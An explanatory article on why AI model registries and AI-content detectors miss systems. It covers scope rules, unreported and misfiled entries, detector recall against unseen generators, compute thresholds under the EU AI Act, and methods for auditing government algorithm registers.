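# Coverage gaps in AI model registries and detection tools

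## What registries and detection tools do, and how they miss systems

An AI registry is a list of AI models, systems or uses, kept by a government, a company or a research group. A detection tool examines a single item, such as an image, a recording or a passage of text. One kind, the detector, checks whether AI made the item. Another, the content filter, checks whether the item belongs to a listed category of harm, regardless of who or what made it. Regulators, journalists and researchers use registries to learn which AI systems exist and who is responsible for them. Platforms and newsrooms use detection tools to sort the material they receive.

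Registries and detection tools both rely on categories that people set in advance. A registry has no entry for a model outside its categories, and a detector may classify a generated picture as a photograph if the generator (a model that produces images, video, speech or text) came out after the detector was developed. A coverage gap is anything that a registry or detection tool should cover but doesn't.

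### What registries list

Governments commonly use registries. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes national registries of the most capable models. It describes a registry as a central database of information about particular products, services, technologies or economic actors, and points to existing ones for drugs, chemicals and nuclear material. AI registries are newer and vary a good deal in what counts as an entry.

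Some governments list their own uses of AI. In the United Kingdom, the Government Digital Service's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub* gives access to records in which public bodies explain how and why they use algorithmic tools. Government departments must publish these records, as must arm's-length bodies (agencies that run at some distance from ministers) that deliver public services or deal directly with the public. Each record describes a tool in use, so many records can involve the same underlying model. Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena (2024), in *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector*, found 83 lists of public-sector algorithms worldwide, 75 of them active. The largest national list, in the United States, held 710 systems, while some lists held six or none.

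Other registries rely on laws that require companies to report. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission must publish and update a list of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, meaning broadly capable models that could cause harm on a large scale (European Commission, *Article 52*). A provider whose model meets the Act's test of high capability has two weeks to notify the Commission. China keeps a comparable list of generative AI services. 国家网信办's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice from the Cyberspace Administration of China, gives a total of 1,245 services that had completed their filing by 31 October 2026.

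Research catalogues do not depend on a duty to report. The research group Epoch AI keeps one, and its staff search for models in publications, news coverage, laboratory releases and benchmark results. According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, the database held 3,545 models on 13 June 2026. To be included, a model must be reliably documented, have a component that learns, and have actually been trained rather than only described in theory. A company can therefore keep a model out of such a catalogue by disclosing nothing about it, just as it can keep one off a legal list by not filing.

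### Coverage and what it is a share of

The *target population* of a registry is everything it is meant to list, such as all image generators on sale to the public in one country. *Coverage* is the share of that population that the registry lists. If 200 such generators are on sale and the registry lists 150 of them, coverage is 75%. If the registry also lists 30 generators that are no longer on sale, coverage is still 75%.

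Defining the target population takes more care than calculating coverage. Epoch AI calls its list of notable models "non-exhaustive" but aims to include most models that were state of the art on release, had over 1,000 citations or a million monthly users, or had equal historical importance. Its inclusion page, however, sets the citation threshold at 5,000. A model with 3,000 citations that met no other criterion would therefore be in the target population under the first definition but not the second.

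A registry's coverage is the share of existing models it lists, which can't be calculated without a count of all models, and nobody has one. Epoch AI lists 1,801 language models and 536 vision models developed since 2018, and describes its coverage there as the most thorough. It lists 215 models from before 2010 and calls its coverage of that period quite sparse. These descriptions are Epoch AI's informed judgements.

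Comparing two overlapping registers gives an upper limit on the share of systems each one covers. Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena found that Amsterdam's own register listed four systems, while the Dutch national register had 41 records for the city. Two systems appeared in both. If each record describes one system, Amsterdam had at least 41 + 4 − 2 = 43 systems, so its own register covered at most 4 of 43 (9%) and the national register at most 41 of 43 (95%). Any system missing from both registers would lower both figures.

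### How detection tools reach an answer

Some tools check for a known mark that the company behind a generator adds to each output, either a signal embedded in the content or an attached record of its origin. EU law has required machine-readable marks on AI-made or AI-edited content since 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, OpenAI uses two such marks: C2PA content credentials, which travel with the file, and SynthID, an invisible watermark. These tools find nothing in an image that never carried the mark, even if a person would see it as a crude forgery.

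Other tools learn patterns from examples. Developers gather many images from known generators and many genuine photographs, then train a program to tell them apart. They don't specify which traces the program should use, so it may rely on something common to all generated images or on a fine texture peculiar to the generators in its training set. Testing it on those same generators will not show which. Content filters match files against a list of known harmful ones, or learn from examples that people have labelled with the listed harms.

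A learned detector usually gives each item a score, say between 0 and 1, and somebody has to choose the *decision threshold*, the score at which the tool flags an item. In a hypothetical example, a threshold of 0.5 flags 980 out of 1,000 AI images and 10 out of 1,000 photographs. *Recall*, the share of items the tool should flag and does, is then 98%. The *false-positive rate*, the share of items it should leave alone but flags, is 1%. Raising the threshold to 0.8 might lower recall to 90% and the false-positive rate to 0.2%. Both numbers are needed to judge a detector, because a program that flags everything has 100% recall but also a 100% false-positive rate.

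An item is *out-of-distribution* if it differs in kind from the data developers used to build the tool, as a satellite picture would for a detector built on portraits. An *unseen generator* is one whose output nobody used to build or tune the detector. Its images are often out-of-distribution, but not always, because a new generator that closely resembles an old one may leave the same traces.

A *closed-set* classifier assigns every image to one of its known classes. If those classes are generators A, B and C, it will attribute an image from generator D to one of those three. The common detector with two outputs, "AI" and "not AI", is also closed-set, so it has to label every unfamiliar image as one or the other. An *open-set* classifier can also return "unknown".

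### Four ways to be missed

A system can escape these lists and tools because

1. the rule excludes it;
2. the rule includes it, but nobody reports it;
3. it stands in the list under the wrong category;
4. the tool receives its output and does not recognise it.

An invented image model, here called Larkspur, can run into all four.

For its first eight months, Larkspur runs only as a research prototype inside the small company that built it. The EU AI Act does not cover models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals. Other rules exclude systems based on secrecy or size. Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena report that the American order behind the federal inventories covers only agencies' non-classified and non-sensitive uses. McKernon and colleagues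 would set the registration threshold above the models of their day, to keep thousands of low-risk models out of the registry. They accept that a system in a high-risk field can be dangerous even if it falls below every size threshold. Whether these exclusions count as gaps depends on the target population. For example, a registry can hold every model its rule requires and still lack most of the generators whose pictures reach a newsroom.

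Larkspur then goes on sale in a country that requires an entry before launch, and the company files nothing. McKernon and colleagues give two motives for not registering, which are to save time and to avoid further regulation. They propose fines and a requirement that business customers check that a model is registered. Entries can also be missing for reasons other than reluctance. In the Open Government Partnership's account of the British standard, Elena Hess-Rheingans of the Government Digital Service says that agreement across departments did not mean teams would send in their records at once, so her team had to plan how to engage them.

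The AI Act also requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, and compliance with this duty gives some idea of how much can go unreported. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by the AI accountability research group AIAL, reported 39 summaries and about 20 models without one a few days after enforcement began. If each summary belongs to one model, about a third were missing. The group calls its analysis preliminary, and some of the missing summaries may exist but not have been found. The European Commission can designate a model for its list of systemic-risk models without a notification from the provider, but it first has to become aware of the model.

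A year later someone at the company files an entry for Larkspur but copies the description from an older product, a photo-editing app built on another firm's model. A count of entries now includes Larkspur, but a search for image models does not find it. In China, the category also determines where a service files. A service with its own model files with the national regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (国家网信办), while an app that only calls a model already on file registers with a local office. The national regulator counted 955 of these lighter registrations by the end of October 2026. An entry in the wrong list would leave the combined total correct but make both separate totals wrong.

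Suppose the company corrects its registry entry. A newsroom then receives a Larkspur picture of a flood that never happened and runs it through a detector whose developers finished training it before Larkspur existed. The detector scores the picture 0.31, below its threshold of 0.5, and labels it "not AI". The corrected entry doesn't help the newsroom unless the detector's developers use it to obtain sample images and retrain. A closed-set tool for *attribution*, which names the generator that made an item, would do worse in one respect, because it would give a definite but false answer by naming an older model.

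The remedy depends on why Larkspur is missing. If the existing rules don't cover it, new rules are needed. If its developer was required to report it and didn't, the rules need to be enforced. If it was misfiled, the registry's entries need to be checked against the actual products. If a detector fails because the generator is new, the detector needs fresh examples of that generator's output, and correcting the registry won't help.

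### Why an advertised recall figure ages

The damage that new generators do to a detector depends on how much of the traffic they produce. In another invented example, a detector has 98% recall on known generators and 50% on new ones, and 40% of the AI images it meets come from new ones. Overall recall is the average of the two rates, weighted by traffic:

0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.788, or 78.8%.

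If *p* is the share of AI images that come from new generators, the same calculation gives a recall of 0.98 − 0.48*p*. Recall falls by 4.8 percentage points for every ten-point increase in *p*.

| Share of AI images from new generators | Overall recall | AI images missed per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.0% | 20 |
| 20% | 88.4% | 116 |
| 40% | 78.8% | 212 |
| 60% | 69.2% | 308 |

When new generators make 40% of the images, they account for 200 of the 212 misses, and known generators account for the other 12. Perfecting the detector on known generators would raise overall recall only from 78.8% to 80%. Because *p* is the share of images, not of generators, a detector trained on nine of the ten generators in use would still have a recall of only 78.8% if the tenth made 40% of the images.

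A vendor would advertise the top row of the table, which shows 98% recall on the day of release, when the test images came from the generators used in training. Repeating the test on the same images years later will still give 98%. By then, however, the public has moved to other generators, and the tool's recall in use has fallen to the levels in the lower rows, even though its code is unchanged. A customer may not notice, because the false-positive rate depends on genuine photographs and doesn't change as long as they stay the same. Lowering the threshold would catch some of the new images but also flag more genuine photographs.

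Registries go out of date in a similar way, as new systems appear after a list is compiled. According to 国家网信办, the Chinese list gained 133 services and 224 apps in September and October 2026. If no entries were removed, a copy made at the end of August would have lacked 11% of the services and 23% of the apps listed at the end of October. Epoch AI tries to add the most prominent releases within days but says that less prominent ones can wait for months, so its catalogue is probably least complete for new, little-known models.

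## Deciding which systems a registry must include

The scope of a registry depends on what counts as one entry, which event triggers a duty to file, which systems are exempt, and who decides whether a system qualifies. Each of these choices excludes some systems before filing begins.

Three invented systems will help compare the rules. *Juniper* is a coding model that took 2 × 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, and only engineers at the laboratory that built it can use it. *Sorrel* designs proteins. It took 2 × 10^23 operations to train, a thousandth of Juniper's total, and anyone can use it online for a fee. *Tansy* is a program that a city uses to rank applicants for housing benefit. It adds up points under forty rules that officials wrote by hand, and it was not trained on data.

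### What counts as one entry

The EU's AI Act distinguishes AI models from AI systems. The European Commission explains in its published FAQ that a model becomes a system only when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. Many systems can share one model, so a complete list of models and a complete list of systems may differ greatly in length. The Act has no separate category for AI agents, which take in information from their surroundings and act on it. Most contain a general-purpose model and count as systems, so the ordinary rules apply to them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, introduces a code that covers agentic AI, but the code describes what a testing body may assess and does not concern registration.

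Other registries count each use of a tool. McKernon and colleagues trace the first significant registry to a 2019 order by New York City's mayor. It covers tools that derive from complex data analysis, support an agency's decisions and have a material effect on the public. Two agencies using the same tool for different purposes could reasonably expect to file separately.

Versions are harder to count. When OpenAI published GPT-3 in 2020, it was a family of eight language models whose sizes spanned three orders of magnitude. McKernon and colleagues count at least fifty models that could now be called GPT-3. They propose letting a developer file one entry per family, based on its most capable members. A new version would need a full entry only if it exceeded the family's best by about 20% in size, training compute, training data or a measured dangerous capability, or if it came out long after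 the first registration (the proposal gives two years in one place and three in another). For any other version, the developer would report only the name.

If each new version becomes the baseline for the next, a model can double in size through four successive 19% increases (1.19^4 ≈ 2.0), each within the 20% margin, without triggering a full entry. Measuring each version against the last full entry would prevent this.

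When companies report by model family, outsiders can miss differences between individual models, as the training-data summaries required by the AI Act show. AIAL found that Google had published a single document for broad groups such as the "Gemma/Gemini Pro family", although the models and their training differed significantly. Anthropic and Mistral published separate summaries for models within a family, and these often revealed important differences, including the date each model went on the market. OpenAI had a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol, and AIAL could not tell whether Luna's was meant to cover both.

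When many related models exist, Epoch AI prefers to list the one that used the most compute and adds others only if they are notable in their own right. Anyone reporting a registry's coverage therefore has to specify whether they are counting model families or individual versions. If there were five families with ten versions each, a registry that listed one version from each family would cover 100% of the families but 10% of the versions.

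### Training compute as the trigger

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The AI Act treats a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", and presumes that it does if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

Under Article 52 of the Act, a provider has two weeks to notify the European Commission after its model meets the condition or after it learns that the model will, so the notice can be due before training ends. In the same notice, the provider may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but it must substantiate the claim, and the Commission rejects arguments that are not supported well enough.

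The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. According to the Commission's answers, a model's autonomy or tool use can be decisive. A provider that disagrees can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

The Commission must publish a list of these models while protecting trade secrets. Article 52 sets no deadline for the first list, and searches in 2026 found no published version, although one may exist. On the day enforcement began, the Commission released a separate list of over 180 organisations, which could easily be mistaken for this one. Help Net Security reports that those organisations had signed a voluntary code on marking AI-generated content.

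Without the list, an outsider can't look up whether a particular model counts. AIAL had to judge for itself that GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol pose systemic risk, based on their size and technical advances. The Commission's private records may be much fuller. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent providers formal questions about safety and security on 29 August 2026. The Commission did not name the recipients, but its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models.

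### How many models will cross the threshold

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimates how many released models will exceed various compute thresholds by the end of each year through 2028. These estimates give some idea of how many models the missing list should contain.

The projection starts with the total compute available for AI. One analysis had it growing 3.4-fold a year, while data on past training suggested 6.3-fold. The projection gives the lower figure three times the weight of the higher one, so compute grows about 4.1-fold a year ((3 × 3.4 + 6.3) / 4). It assumes that 40% of this compute goes into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The largest model of each year takes roughly 5% to 50% of the training share.

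They divided the compute among models of different sizes using a pattern from 2017 to 2023, when each tenfold step up in model size received roughly 8 to 13 times as much compute in total. A simulation drew models in each size group until the group's compute ran out, then counted the models above each threshold. They ran it 1,000 times with varying assumptions. The table gives the median count, with the range containing 90% of the runs in brackets.

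| End of year | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

Kumar and Manning tested the method on 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within the predicted range. They call this considerable evidence for the forecast. On its own, the test would arguably call for more caution, because the spending pattern came from those same years, so a good fit was expected.

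The 2024 figures are a slightly better test because the pattern was not based on them. The median estimate was 23 models above 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch AI had recorded 24. But Kumar and Manning had still taken the size of that year's largest model from the record.

The number of models the EU list should hold may differ from the forecast. The forecast's medians are probably too low, because the underlying data come from Epoch AI's notable models and leave out obscure ones. But the list could also be shorter than forecast, because some models never reach the EU market, image and video generators may not count as general-purpose, and models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Still, if the Commission published a list of ten models at the end of 2026, that would be far below 51, the bottom of the forecast range, and an auditor would need to find out whether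 exclusions explain the difference.

A fixed threshold catches more models every year, which strains the regulator and burdens more developers. Kumar and Manning also tested a moving threshold that catches any new model within a factor of ten of the largest so far. The median number it catches stays at 14 to 16 new models a year, with a 90% range of 6 to 35. However, this threshold rises as the largest model grows. If the largest model took 10^26 FLOP to train, a new one at 5 × 10^25 would be included. Once the largest reached 10^27, a new model with the same compute and capabilities would be left out.

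### What compute misses, and why regulators use it

Compute measures the resources used to train a model, and developers keep getting more ability from the same amount. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. A level that takes 3 × 10^25 FLOP to reach today would take 10^25 next year and about 3.3 × 10^24 the year after, well under the EU threshold.

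Within one company, too, a more capable model can take less compute to train than a weaker one. Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier OpenAI model. A threshold between the two would have included GPT-4.5 and left out GPT-5. The estimate doesn't by itself put GPT-5 below 10^25 FLOP.

Small specialised models are the other weak point. To catch them, McKernon and colleagues combine several triggers, and a model that meets any one of them would have to register:

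- at least 10^26 FLOP of training compute;
- at least 10^14 tokens (word fragments) of training data;
- at least 10^12 parameters active while the model runs;
- at least 10^23 FLOP, if the model trained mainly on data from a high-risk field or has been shown to make dangerous work in one easier. The fields are nuclear technology, chemical weapons, biology, cyber-attacks and self-replication.

A compute threshold is arguably a better first filter than the alternatives. Kumar and Manning cite earlier work arguing that compute correlates with capability and risk, and is easier to quantify than other inputs. A developer can also predict compute before training ends, when the finished model cannot yet be tested. McKernon and colleagues would prefer to use capability tests, but in 2024 they judged the available ones inadequate and proposed using compute, data and size until better tests were available.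 The Commission can adjust the EU threshold, and can use the rebuttal and designation procedures to correct cases where the threshold wrongly includes or excludes a model.

Designation makes coverage harder to measure. An auditor can mostly use training compute to tell whether a model above 10^25 FLOP belongs to the target population, but whether a model below that threshold belongs depends on a judgement the Commission may not have made yet. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act turns systemic risk into a flexible but uncertain legal category. An auditor can work around this by reporting coverage separately for models above the threshold and for designated ones.

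### Intended use as the trigger

The AI Act also has a database of high-risk *systems*, and whether a system belongs in it depends on what the system is for. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses in eight areas, including biometrics, education and law enforcement. When the Commission prepared the Act, it estimated that about 85% of AI systems would face no requirements at all. The database will not list those systems even if every provider complies.

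Article 6(3) lets some systems in the eight areas out of the high-risk class if they pose no significant risk of harm. A system may qualify because it

- performs a narrow procedural task;
- improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- spots departures from earlier decision patterns without replacing human review;
- only prepares material for an assessment.

This exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. The provider decides whether its own system qualifies and must document its reasoning before launch. National authorities can ask to see the document.

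Article 49 of the EU AI Act sets out who must register, and Article 71 establishes the database. Providers must register high-risk systems in the listed areas, as well as systems they have exempted under Article 6(3). AI that is high-risk because it forms part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, does not have to be registered. Entries for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a secure section that the public can't see, and critical infrastructure systems go into national registers. A researcher therefore can't tell from the public database whether the police have registered a system.

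In November 2025 the Commission proposed dropping the registration of self-exempted systems. This would have let a provider classify its system as low-risk without leaving a public record. The final regulation, adopted in July 2026, kept the registration requirement, which its recitals call "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". However, it deleted two of the items that providers had to supply. Outsiders will be able to see that a provider claimed the exemption, but these rules give them no right to read the full assessment behind it.

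The same regulation postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for systems in the eight areas and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It is less clear when the duty to register starts. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the relevant chapter, but the duty to register is in Section 5. However, the rules that define a high-risk system are in Section 1, so it is hard to see what providers would have to register as high-risk before those rules apply.

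Older systems create a longer-lasting gap. The high-risk rules apply to a system put on the market before their start date only if its design later changes significantly. New copies of the same type and model are exempt on the same terms. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

Suppose companies in one country use 100 hiring tools in 2029, and 70 of them went on sale before December 2027 and have not changed since. If the other 30 are all registered, compliance is 100%, but the database covers only 30% of the tools in use.

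### Release as the trigger

Many rules also apply only once a system reaches the public or the market. McKernon and colleagues would require registration before public deployment. They acknowledge that a model can cause harm earlier, for example if it escapes control during testing or if someone leaks its *weights*, the learned numbers that make it work. They chose deployment because developers cannot reliably report capabilities at an early stage and many experimental models never leave the laboratory. Other industries register earlier. American drug companies do so before clinical trials, and pesticide makers do so before manufacturing. In the long term, McKernon and colleagues want governments to have information about AI models during development too.

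China's algorithm registry, which the government announced in 2021 and later expanded, covers algorithms that generate new content or have "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", according to McKernon and colleagues. Publishing such an algorithm triggers the duty to register, and developers then have ten days to report their name, the field of application and a self-assessment. The registry's main purpose is to manage AI's effect on public opinion, so a dangerous model with no such effect may not need an entry.

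The EU also distinguishes between models and systems here. According to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*, a marked-up copy of the Act, the law applies to providers who place general-purpose models on the market, but for systems it also applies to those who put them into service, which includes a company's own use. A laboratory that built a tool to rank its own job applicants could therefore have to register the tool even if it never sold it, while the model inside stayed off the list of models.

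### Who decides

In most of these schemes, developers classify their own products, and they often have a reason to choose the category with lighter requirements. McKernon and colleagues expect developers to put as many models as possible into one family to reduce their reporting. The researchers propose holding every model in a family to the strictest requirement that applies to any member, so that careless grouping adds to the developer's obligations.

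Regulators can check how a system was classified only if they know the system exists. In August 2026 the AI Office sent questions to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed training-data summaries and had not taken part in informal talks, according to Mondaq. It could identify them because anyone who knows of a model can see that its summary is missing. A missing entry for a high-risk system is much harder to notice, since the system may run inside one employer's personnel department.

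Epoch AI's own staff decide which models to include. Besides the criteria described earlier, a model counts as notable if its training cost more than $1 million in 2023 dollars or at least 1% of the cost of the most expensive model to date, whichever is greater. The threshold therefore rises as the most expensive models cost more. If the most expensive model had cost $500 million, the threshold would be $5 million. A cheaper model can still qualify if it leads its field. Epoch AI gives the example of GraphCast, a weather model that it accepts as state of the art based on comparisons with rival forecasting models. Staff may also add models at their discretion, which makes the catalogue more flexible but makes the selection harder for others to reproduce.

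### The three cases compared

| Scheme | Juniper (internal coding model) | Sorrel (protein design) | Tansy (hand-written scoring rules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU list of systemic-risk models | Out unless it goes on the market | Out: not general-purpose | Out: not a general-purpose model |
| EU high-risk database | Out while it only writes code | Out: not a listed use | In, if it counts as AI |
| China's algorithm registry | Out: unpublished | Doubtful | Probably out |
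| Proposal by McKernon and colleagues | Out: no public deployment | In | Out: no training |
| Epoch AI's catalogue | In only if reliably documented | In if reliably documented | Out: does not learn |

Sorrel used a fiftieth of the compute that triggers the EU presumption. The Commission also could not designate Sorrel, however dangerous the model turned out to be, because its power of designation covers only general-purpose models. The proposal by McKernon and colleagues does include Sorrel, because it was trained on biological data and used twice the 10^23 FLOP threshold for such models. In China, whether Sorrel must be registered depends on whether a protein design counts as generated content.

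It is unclear whether Tansy counts as AI. The European Commission says that the Act covers systems that reason from rules and facts encoded by human experts, as well as those that learn from data, but whether adding up points counts as reasoning is debatable. Table.Media's *What is an AI system?* (2025) reports that two members of the European Parliament asked the Commission how AI differs from simple statistical procedures, and that its answer left many questions open. If Tansy does count as AI, it belongs in the database because it assesses people's eligibility for public benefits, and the exemption doesn't apply because it profiles them. New York City's definition might exclude Tansy because its rules weren't derived from data analysis. A register of "algorithmic tools", such as the British one, is more likely to include it.

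Juniper is the most powerful of the three and the hardest to find. Combining all five lists would not help, because none of them requires the laboratory to report a coding model that only its own staff use. Epoch AI could add Juniper without the laboratory's consent, but it would need reliable documentation, most of which the laboratory holds.

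## Checking a registry against independent evidence

To find AI systems missing from a registry, an auditor has to look for evidence of systems elsewhere and then check whether the registry lists them. Government registers suit this check because public bodies leave records outside the register when they sign contracts, answer questions in parliament and respond to requests for information.

### The audit procedure

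An audit takes five steps:

1. Fix the date and the scope: the day the audit describes, the rule that decides which systems belong, and what counts as one entry.
2. Collect independent traces of systems, such as contracts, replies to information requests, parliamentary answers, impact assessments and press reports.
3. Match each trace to a registry entry, comparing the supplier, the purpose and the office that uses the system as well as the name.
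4. Sort every mismatch as out of scope, exempt, unreported or misclassified.
5. Publish the denominator, which is the number of systems that should have an entry, with the list behind it and any cases that remain open.

The rule covers exempt systems but lets the agency withhold them, for example to protect national security. It does not cover out-of-scope systems.

In an invented example, an auditor collects 80 traces of AI tools in one ministry. Twenty are duplicates, which leaves 60 systems. Thirteen of these are out of scope and two are exempt, so 45 should have a registry entry. Of those, 30 have a correct entry, six have an entry in the wrong category and nine have none. Coverage is 36 out of 45, or 80%, but only 30 out of 45 (67%) would turn up in a search by category. If the auditor had included the out-of-scope and exempt systems and divided 36 by 60, the reported coverage would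 have been 60%.

Some cases will remain unresolved. If the auditor can't tell whether five of the nine unlisted tools fall under the rule, coverage is between 80% (36 of 45, if all five do) and 90% (36 of 40, if none does). Publishing that range is better than picking one end. The range covers only systems that left a trace, and the rest need a separate estimate.

### What counts as a trace

Parliamentary answers are useful because they often name a system and its owner. Rachel Blake (2026) told the British parliament in *Treasury*, a June answer, that ministers and officials at the finance ministry can use HMT-GPT, an internal tool that runs on Claude and ChatGPT. An auditor could search the British transparency records for that name and, if nothing came up, read the scope rule.

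That rule is in the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024). A tool needs a record if it significantly influences decisions that affect the public, or if it interacts with the public directly. In the policy's examples, civil servants' occasional use of Microsoft Copilot to summarise meetings needs no record, but a language model that summarises submissions from the public for officials who will then make decisions does. HMT-GPT could therefore be out of scope when staff use it for meeting notes and in scope when they use it for consultation responses. The auditor would have to find out how staff use it before calling it unreported.

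Laws that authorize automated decisions can also point to systems missing from a registry. In October 2025 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner looked at 23 agencies that have legal authority to let computer programs make decisions. According to IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*, four of them (17%) disclosed that they do so. Nine more mentioned automated decisions without confirming that they used them, and ten did not mention them at all. The 19 agencies that didn't disclose use are worth checking, but legal authority is weaker evidence than a contract because an agency may never have used it.

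One of the 23 agencies had published a statement that it does not use AI without human oversight. The commissioner's office found that the agency's online portal calculates fees automatically, and an official explanatory document for the relevant rules confirmed this. The statement could still be accurate, because a fee calculator may not be AI, but someone reading it to find out which decisions a machine makes would not learn about the calculator.

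Other evidence can be hard to obtain. The Scottish Government told one person who asked about its use of AI that the information was spread across departments, with no central system, and that gathering it would cost more than the £600 limit for such requests. It suggested asking about a single business area or splitting the questions up. An auditor would do well to start with requests that each cover one named office or contract.

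Spending records have a similar weakness. IDM's *NSW Agencies Cannot Say What AI They Run* reports that an audit in New South Wales found most agencies don't track AI spending centrally. Impact assessments miss older systems. Of the 15 AI projects the audit reviewed, two had never gone through the state's assessment framework because they were already running when it was introduced. An auditor who relied on assessments alone would have missed those two, so it is better to combine several kinds of evidence.

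### The British records and the missing total

By April 2026 the British government had published 125 transparency records, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. The Government Digital Service's repository held 157 by 23 November. The 26% increase shows that departments kept filing, but not whether coverage improved, because the number of tools in use may have grown faster.

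Members of parliament have asked whether the government keeps a register of AI systems and how many AI tools it uses. In *Government Departments*, an answer of 13 February to the question about a register, technology minister Murray (2026) pointed to the transparency records. Eleven days later, in a second answer with the same title, he was responding to a question about how many AI tools were in live use across central government. He gave no figure, explaining that there is "no single mandated reporting mechanism that centrally tallies every operational tool". He added that work under the government's AI action plan was improving reporting.

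The government did set itself one measurable target, promising to publish, by the end of 2025, records for all the in-scope tools that departments had identified as of March 2025. *Designing transparency for government AI* reports that it succeeded. However, the promise covered only a list that departments drew up themselves. It left out any tool that a department overlooked, any tool that arrived after March 2025, and every tool at the public bodies attached to departments.

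An auditor has to remove three kinds of record from the count of 157 before comparing it with a list of tools that must be registered. Some records may describe tools that nobody uses any more, because under the policy, departments mark a tool's record "Retired" when they retire the tool. Organisations outside the mandate may also file records, as may teams whose tools have not yet reached the pilot stage, when the duty to register starts.

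Most exemptions under the policy should be visible in the records. They follow Britain's freedom of information law. If part of a record is sensitive, the department should describe it in broader terms or write "EXEMPT" in the field with a general reason. It may withhold the whole record only in the rare cases where it would refuse even to confirm that the tool exists. Under the policy, departments should not claim commercial secrecy too freely, and suppliers should accept openness as a condition of selling to the state. So if a department has confirmed a tool that a newspaper described in detail, and there's no record of it, an exemption is unlikely to be the reason.

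Murray also explained how the government enforces the duty, which is a policy rather than a law. A team that requests money for an in-scope tool must commit to publishing a record before it receives the funds. This is a sensible form of enforcement, but it can mislead auditors who check the registry against contracts. Contracts mainly reveal tools that needed a new budget, and these are more likely to have a record than tools that arrived as a free trial or as a new feature in the department's existing software. Such an audit can therefore overestimate the registry's coverage.

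Suppose a registry has records for 90% of separately funded tools and 40% of the others, and the two groups are the same size. An auditor who checked it only against contracts would report 90% coverage, when the true figure was 65%. Press reports and accounts from staff would give a better idea of which tools were adopted without a purchase.

### What silence means in the Dutch and German registers

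The Netherlands opened a national algorithm register in December 2022. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) reviews the research on such registers and cites a 2024 study by Nieuwenhuizen, which found that more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing.

This is strong evidence of a gap, but it doesn't show how large the gap is. A municipality with no entries may use no algorithms, use some that it doesn't consider reportable, or not have filed yet. The share of municipalities with no entries also differs from the share of missing systems. If ten municipalities have 100 systems between them, and the four largest run 80 of those and list them all, the register covers 80% of systems even though six of the ten municipalities have filed nothing. Systems can also be missing when a municipality does file. Amsterdam files, but the comparison of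 its own register with the national one showed that each lacked systems the other held.

A register can remove some of the doubt about missing entries by requiring organisations with nothing to list to declare this in a nil return. Australia's system works roughly this way. Of 110 statements from Australian government bodies, 14 declare that the body uses no AI. Unlike an empty page in the Dutch register, such a declaration is a claim that an auditor can test against a contract or a press report.

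Germany has no national AI register. Peljto and colleagues examined the two main platforms that publish information about AI systems there. The Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten ("marketplace of AI possibilities") lists AI in public administration. The Plattform Lernende Systeme ("learning systems platform") focuses on research and industry, and listed 1,305 projects when they extracted its data.

They built a checklist from Lorenz's 2025 proposal for a German register, turning its goals into items that an outsider could check. They graded each platform on each item as "yes", "no", "partially" or "no access". "No access" is for things the public can't see, such as how the operators review submissions. This grade separates gaps in the auditor's knowledge from gaps in the register, which a pass-or-fail list would not do.

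Both platforms did reasonably well on basic facts about each system and poorly on risk. The research platform published no risk classification or assessment. The government marketplace gave a risk classification without details, and its fields for data protection impact assessments were empty, without explanation, for every system that Peljto and colleagues analysed. They count an empty field as partly fulfilled because the platform provides a place for the information. That seems generous, since an empty field is no more informative to a reader than a missing one.

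The checklist also gives every item the same weight, so the marketplace loses as much for leaving out an institution's logo as for leaving out the results of a fundamental rights assessment. Peljto and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against reading their charts as an overall score. A more basic limit is that the checklist covers only the systems already on a platform, so a register that listed ten systems out of a thousand could get full marks.

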